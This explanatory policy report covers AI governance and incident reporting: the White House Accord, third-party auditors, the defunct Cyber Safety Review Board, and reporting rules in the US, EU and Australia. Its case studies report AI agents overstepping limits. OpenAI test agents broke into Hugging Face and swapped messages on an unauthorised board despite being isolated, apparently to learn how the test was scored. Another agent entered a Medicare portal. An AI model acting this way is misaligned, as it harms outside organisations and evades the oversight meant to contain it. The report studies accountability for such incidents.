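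A 2004 federal law gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust damages if their procedures are open and balanced, but it doesn't protect the companies that take part. Three large developers who wrote the rules among themselves would have difficulty claiming that their procedures were balanced. Including small developers, customers and independent scientists would strengthen that claim and improve the standards.

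### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign. The 308-word accord has no legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

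Each company promised controls to monitor its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord establishes no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both comply while checking different things.

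CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials and the signatories agreed on a timetable in early December. By 31 December 2026 each company should have formed its internal team, hired its auditor and announced a process for its controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards in place, and its board committee "will aim" to have met. The companies may therefore choose their auditors before settling the standards the auditors will apply.

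Meta is not one of the three companies planning the standards authority. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces a post in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the Accord "a significant positive step". Under the Accord, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and Zuckerberg stressed the controls that each developer would put in place. He also described the Accord as a starting point for industry-wide standards.

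Making each company responsible for its own models has advantages. When a model causes harm, its developer can't say a committee of competitors approved it. The Accord also gives each company's board a named duty. Managers would answer to their board, but the Accord doesn't require the board to report to anyone outside the company, so the company itself would still have no forum in Bovens's sense.

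The American chemical industry's voluntary programme, Responsible Care, which had no serious penalties in its early years, suggests how such promises can turn out. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members improved their environmental performance no faster than other chemical companies, and possibly more slowly. AI developers attract far more scrutiny than most chemical companies did, which may make them more careful to keep their promises.

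The most important sentence in the Accord may be the one saying that the companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests that this sentence could work as the narrow antitrust waiver Amodei has asked for. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. The Accord might discourage federal officials from bringing a similar case, but because it is voluntary, it can't change the antitrust statutes or stop private plaintiffs from suing.

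### Verifiers that answer to a government

Another approach leaves the checking to private organisations but lets a government decide which ones qualify. The best-known example is California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. In an early version, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and could have revoked the designation of any body that lost its independence. A developer with a certificate would have had a legal advantage in some lawsuits over injuries or property damage.

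That advantage would give developers a reason to take part while keeping certification voluntary. It would also make a lenient certificate valuable. If developers can choose among competing verifiers, the strictest may lose business, and a verifier's carelessness could make an injured person's lawsuit harder. The bill did not become law that year. California's current statute instead requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam's *United States*. In November 2026 the state recommended further legislation, including safety standards and ongoing oversight of developers, according to Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

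Several federal bills would also require independent audits, but Tam notes that none had become law by late November. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated privately. Under it, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the largest developers and would have to report certain imminent dangers to the department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model.

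Anthropic's draft would give the evaluator, the department and the court separate jobs, so an investigator could find out who had failed to act. But the 72-hour limit applies only to the evaluator, and the department would need its own deadline. The threshold for a halt is also high. The government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would override some state laws on audits and incident reporting, which gives a large developer a commercial reason to support it.

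Who pays the auditor may matter as much as who licenses it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit on particles, when the true figure was about 59 per cent. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other teams repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

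The experiment changed several rules together, so it can't show which one made the difference. Smoke is also much easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. But developers could copy the design without waiting for a law. Each would pay into one fund, and someone outside the industry would assign the auditors and order repeats of some tests.

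## Reporting and investigating AI incidents across agencies

Auditors look for faults before anyone gets hurt. When something goes wrong anyway, the response involves reporting the incident, receiving the report, investigating, and acting on the findings. A government must also decide whom to name in public. A different organisation can handle each job, and information about an incident can get lost between any two of them.

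### An American board for computer break-ins

The United States used to have a joint board for investigating serious hacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board. The Department of Homeland Security launched it in February 2022, on an order from President Biden, and modelled it on the NTSB, which investigates air accidents. The board could have up to 20 members, who came from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency and from companies including Google and Microsoft.

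The NTSB can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over evidence, but the cyber board depended on companies to cooperate. The board also had no regulatory or enforcement powers, according to CRN's *Microsoft Slammed By U.S. Board Over Cloud Email Breach*.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's best-known case was a 2023 break-in at Microsoft. Hackers linked to China got into mailboxes belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to IT Brew's *Microsoft email intrusion should never have happened, Cyber Safety Review Board says* (2024). They stole tens of thousands of emails from the State Department, which noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

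The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) blames Microsoft for the intrusion. Its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024), calls the intrusion "preventable" and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". The board also criticised Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate explanation of the hack online. Microsoft admitted the error to the board in November 2023 but didn't correct it until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so.

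So a board without subpoena power can still find a company at fault and criticize it harshly. But Microsoft had strong reasons to cooperate. The US government was a victim and a major customer, and the State Department had its own records to compare with the company's answers. A company that sold nothing to the government could have refused more easily. Even with Microsoft's help, the board never learned how the hackers had stolen the digital key they used. A subpoena might not have helped, since Microsoft said it didn't know.

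The board's finding about culture named Microsoft but no individual manager. In June 2024 a House committee questioned Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who said the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. Microsoft also tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, wrote that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve, though as a board member he had an interest in the board's success.

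The board could also choose not to review a case. Biden had told it to begin with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies entered federal agencies' networks through a software update. It first studied a flaw in different software and never published a full review of SolarWinds.

Members of the Cyber Safety Review Board had other jobs that created conflicts of interest. The usual deputy chair, Heather Adkins, worked for Google, which competes with Microsoft in cloud computing. Dmitri Alperovitch acted as deputy for the Microsoft review, but he had co-founded CrowdStrike, another Microsoft competitor. Excluding everyone with such a connection would have left few people who understood how large cloud services work. The NTSB deals with this problem by letting airlines and manufacturers help gather facts but not analyze them or determine the cause. A board for AI incidents could do the same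 with developers' engineers.

### The end of the board

On 20 January 2025 the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Benjamin Huffman, ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees. Cybersecurity Dive reported that he cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". The Cyber Safety Review Board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had hacked nine American telecommunications firms.

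Annie Fixler, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, considered such turnover fairly standard when administrations change but regretted anything that would delay the investigation. *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a blog post by someone who had worked with two of the department's other committees, called the dismissals purely political and contrary to past practice. The investigation lost all its members at once, and the department does not appear to have replaced them.

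In March 2025 the department also listed its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board for termination, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025). That board had brought together public officials and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and other technology companies. The government no longer had either body when AI agents began breaking into outside systems the following year.

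### Three reports on the Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. As in the Microsoft case, a victim noticed the attack first. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may misbehave, published their own. Only OpenAI could supply the agents' internal reasoning, so the outside investigators depended on the company they were investigating. They could challenge its interpretation of the records, but it would have been harder to tell whether the records were complete.

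The three reports agreed that roughly 700 of about 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. METR reported that these agents, which OpenAI was supposed to have isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The reports' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they drew on largely the same records.

METR also concluded that the agents' apparent motive was mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. This affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would not remove an agent's reason to look for the scoring system. But the conclusion is an interpretation of what the agents wrote, and investigators can't yet be sure that a model's written reasoning shows why it acted.

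METR described its investigation as one into the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Such an investigation can explain what the agents did without establishing which people had a duty to contain them. The same question remained open after the break-ins during Irregular's tests. OpenAI was best placed to answer it, but naming a manager could have helped anyone who wanted to sue the company.

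Publishing separately at least made each organisation accountable for its own findings and let METR state its view of the motive without OpenAI's agreement. METR has since become one of the evaluators working inside OpenAI, which should give it better access in another investigation but also more to lose if OpenAI dislikes the result.

Axios reported that in September Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry into the breach. A Senate committee can compel testimony, which neither METR nor Redwood could do.

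### How long the Medicare report took

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its past runs for other misbehaviour. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the search found activity on several Australian government websites. While researching spending on medicine, one agent had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

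The dates come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
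| 11 September | The agency's security staff found the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and three cyber and AI bodies learned of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in New York | 97 |

Other accounts, including The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, date the breach to 18 June. This is probably because of time zones, since the breach happened before dawn on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

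OpenAI noticed nothing for the first 54 of the 97 days. A rule that developers must report a breach within 72 hours of discovering it would have brought the notice forward from 10 September to about 15 August, but only better monitoring would have shortened that initial period. A reporting deadline without a requirement to monitor agents also gives developers a slight reason not to look for breaches.

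OpenAI then delivered the news through a poor channel, an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff checked it in a "daily sweep", and nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* notes that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government was formally told. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by the time they met, though that doesn't show Altman knew.

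The government also caused a delay. Services Australia needed time to confirm that the email was genuine, but nine days passed before Australia's AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about it. IDM's *ANAO Report finds Cybersecurity shortcomings* reports that, in an earlier audit, the national auditor had found the design of the agency's procedures for investigating and responding to incidents only "partly effective".

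The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had not started an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI, Services Australia and several other agencies knew about the breach by then. Any of them could presumably have made a report, but it isn't clear that any of them was required to.

### The review and its 18 recommendations

The government ordered a rapid review. The prime minister's department ran it with help from Services Australia, the AI Safety Institute, the Office of AI, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber defence. Together they had the right knowledge, but Services Australia was helping to review its own response.

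Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that on 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations and published them without the findings behind them. Readers could therefore see what the reviewers wanted to change but not who they thought had been slow. In the same announcement, ministers called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". The emails and text messages showing the delays inside government came out two weeks later because a senator had asked for them.

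Three of the recommendations deal directly with reporting and responsibility:

- The government should consider requiring developers to report safety incidents by a deadline, including misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that a model's developer did not intend.
- It should explore legal protection for those who report incidents and near misses.
- Its legal and police agencies should consider changes to the criminal law, possibly including an offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models.

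None of these is a duty yet. The review recommended considering a new offence, but some headlines made that sound like a decision to create one.

The government also proposed a regulator for AI safety. iTnews quotes ministers as saying it would be able to impose "significant penalties" on developers and would work with the AI Safety Institute, which has the technical expertise. This division is sensible because the regulator would be responsible for the decision to penalise a company even if it relied on the institute's analysis. Legislation is due in 2027. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government has yet to define an "incident" or a "frontier AI company", or to specify how fast a "rapid" report must be.

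The plan deals mostly with what developers must do, but government agencies need a named person responsible too. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* advises large organisations, including government bodies, to make a named executive accountable for AI risks. If Services Australia had made one official responsible for passing on any report from an AI developer within a day, the prime minister's office would probably have known a week earlier.

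### America's Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. The task force of senior officials reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times reports that its charter also lists two outside participants: David Sacks, an investor, and Condoleezza Rice, whom the developers had shortlisted to chair their own standards authority.

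At its first meeting, on 15 October, the group set up three committees, as CNA reported:

| Committee | Leader | His regular job |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and response | Emil Michael | The Pentagon's chief technology officer |
| Critical infrastructure | Scott Kupor | Head of the federal personnel office |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |

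Michael's committee is to work out how developers can warn the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. It is also considering whether to make these warnings compulsory. It has 120 days to report, so its deadline is 12 February 2027 if the count began at the first meeting.

MeriTalk reported that Clayton said of AI systems that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He was discussing a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests. He said officials immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and stop it happening again. The instruction was reasonable, but a developer that ignored a similar one might not be breaking any law, because the Force can only recommend rules. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would handle enforcement.

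Democrats in Congress have questioned whether a task force can replace enforceable safeguards. A temporary group is also an awkward place to send reports, because a developer that discovers a breach next March will need to know who has taken over Michael's job.

The White House had put Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, jointly in charge of seeing that companies carry out the White House Accord. Cairncross then clashed with other officials over AI security and left the government, according to Geller (2026), in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*. On 23 November, Starks (2026), in *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee*, reported that Clayton would take over as acting director. Until the Senate confirms a successor, Clayton will hold both of the posts that were supposed to share the work.

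Outsiders know whom to summon, but nobody can give three demanding jobs full attention, and Clayton has lost the colleague best placed to notice if he neglected one. As intelligence chief, he also oversees the agencies' assessments of AI threats. An assessment showing that the Force's policy was failing would embarrass Clayton, who is responsible for publishing it. Analysts might worry about embarrassing him, given the dismissals over the Tren de Aragua memo under his predecessor.

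Attorney General Todd Blanche set up a separate Justice Department task force with a memorandum on 13 October. ExecutiveGov reports that it will coordinate the department's AI cases and be the department's main contact with Clayton's group. When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it as an investigation begins and again before they file charges or settle, except in an emergency.

This should stop two offices from pursuing the same case without knowing it. But the task force mainly focuses on foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI, and nobody appears to have intended a crime in the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches. Such a case might belong to the Justice Department, Ferguson's committee or the FTC, and each could reasonably wait for the others to act.

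### Who must report what

California and the European Union already legally require some AI developers to report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must report the incident within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. The EU's AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

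| Arrangement | Must developers report? | Who receives reports | Who can act against a developer | Whom the public learns about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | The state attorney general | Nobody by name; yearly anonymised summaries from 2027 |
| European Union | Yes, serious incidents | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The European Commission | No general duty to publish names |
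| US Super Intelligence Force | Not yet | Michael's committee is designing the system | The FTC or the Justice Department | Not settled |
| Australia's plan | Yes, once it becomes law | The Australian government | The proposed regulator | Not settled |
| Paris call | By voluntary promise | Unclear | Nobody clearly designated | Unclear |

Suppose a San Francisco developer's AI agent enters a French hospital's computers during a test and copies some administrative files. Nobody is hurt. California's definition of a reportable incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the developer probably has no duty to report in California. The EU's definition requires serious harm, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, and copying administrative files may not qualify. Neither set of rules clearly obliges the developer to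 tell the hospital.

If a patient dies because the agent disabled a machine, the developer faces the opposite problem. It must report to California within 15 days. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps developers show they comply with the AI Act, gives it ten days to send a first report to the AI Office. French police, the US Justice Department and Clayton's group may also want an account. Each could assume another was leading the investigation, much as American agencies did with the warning about Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab.

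Overlapping duties therefore apply to the worst incidents, and almost none apply to mild ones. The Medicare breach was mild and probably fell below both the Californian and the European thresholds. Mild cases are also much more common, so investigators could learn most from them before someone is hurt. FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* reports that Albanese, when he announced the breach, did not know about dozens of similar cases involving other organisations, which he would have learned about from a shared record.

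The Paris call for AI safety and security, from November 2026, goes some way towards a system for reporting AI incidents. Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to BetaKit, the companies promised to give early warnings and to shut down systems that go wrong, but it is unclear how anyone will enforce this. A promise to give early warnings also needs to specify who should be warned and how soon.

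In a statement issued in Venice in September 2024, a group of scientists that included Yoshua Bengio and, from China, Andrew Yao called for international agreements under which national safety authorities would register advanced models and share incident reports. Governments could use an international registry to learn that similar agents had misbehaved in five countries, even if each government knew of only one case. The registry would need a named owner for each entry and a way to merge duplicate reports, so that one serious incident reported by six agencies would not be counted as six.

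### Protection for those who report

A developer that reports its own mistake gives its critics evidence against it. Suppose reporting a breach costs a company $20 million in penalties and lost business, while hiding it costs nothing unless someone finds out, and the chance of that is 10 per cent. A company that cares only about money will report only if getting caught would cost more than $200 million. If legal protection halves the cost of reporting, that threshold falls to $100 million. Doubling the chance of getting caught, through better monitoring or more outside evaluators, has the same effect.

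Australia already has "limited use" protections for some cyber incidents. They restrict how officials can use information that a company volunteers, so a regulator can't simply use the company's own report against it. Parliament's AI committee recommended extending these protections to frontier developers, but Piper Alderman notes that the November announcement did not mention this. A narrow extension would protect the report but leave regulators free to prove the same facts from other evidence, while a broad one would let a careless developer escape penalties by reporting an incident quickly.

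Aviation has a tested model for reporting minor incidents. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before adding the reports to a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration generally won't penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, as long as it involved no crime or accident. NASA can't punish anyone, which makes it easier to confide in. Clayton's group has put reporting and enforcement in neighbouring committees, so a developer that warns Michael may reasonably worry that Ferguson will soon hear about it.

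Legal protection does little about bad publicity, which may worry a developer more than a fine. In the example, if half of the $20 million came from lost customers, a company with complete immunity would still lose $10 million by reporting. Keeping its name secret would prevent that loss too, but then customers couldn't avoid a developer with a poor record, and a legislature wouldn't know whom to question.

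After an air crash, the NTSB publishes its findings and names the companies involved, but US law bars people suing for damages from using its report as evidence. They have to prove their case from the underlying facts. An AI incident board could work the same way. It could also keep reports of near misses anonymous, as NASA does in aviation, and name the developer whenever an AI agent had entered someone else's system. The board should tell the system's owners first, since they may need to fix the vulnerability before others find it.

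The timing of an announcement can benefit those who make it. The Australian messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would reveal the breach before they were ready. Albanese made it public in New York while he was urging the United Nations to support AI safeguards. He had known for only about five days, so the timing may have been a coincidence. Publishing incidents a fixed number of days after the victim is told would spare both developers and ministers the suspicion that they chose the date to suit themselves.

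Protecting companies doesn't help an engineer who knows that her employer is withholding a report. California's law bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing critical safety risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a serious danger. This leaves out employees with other jobs and people who work for contractors, any of whom may be the first to notice an agent in the wrong network.
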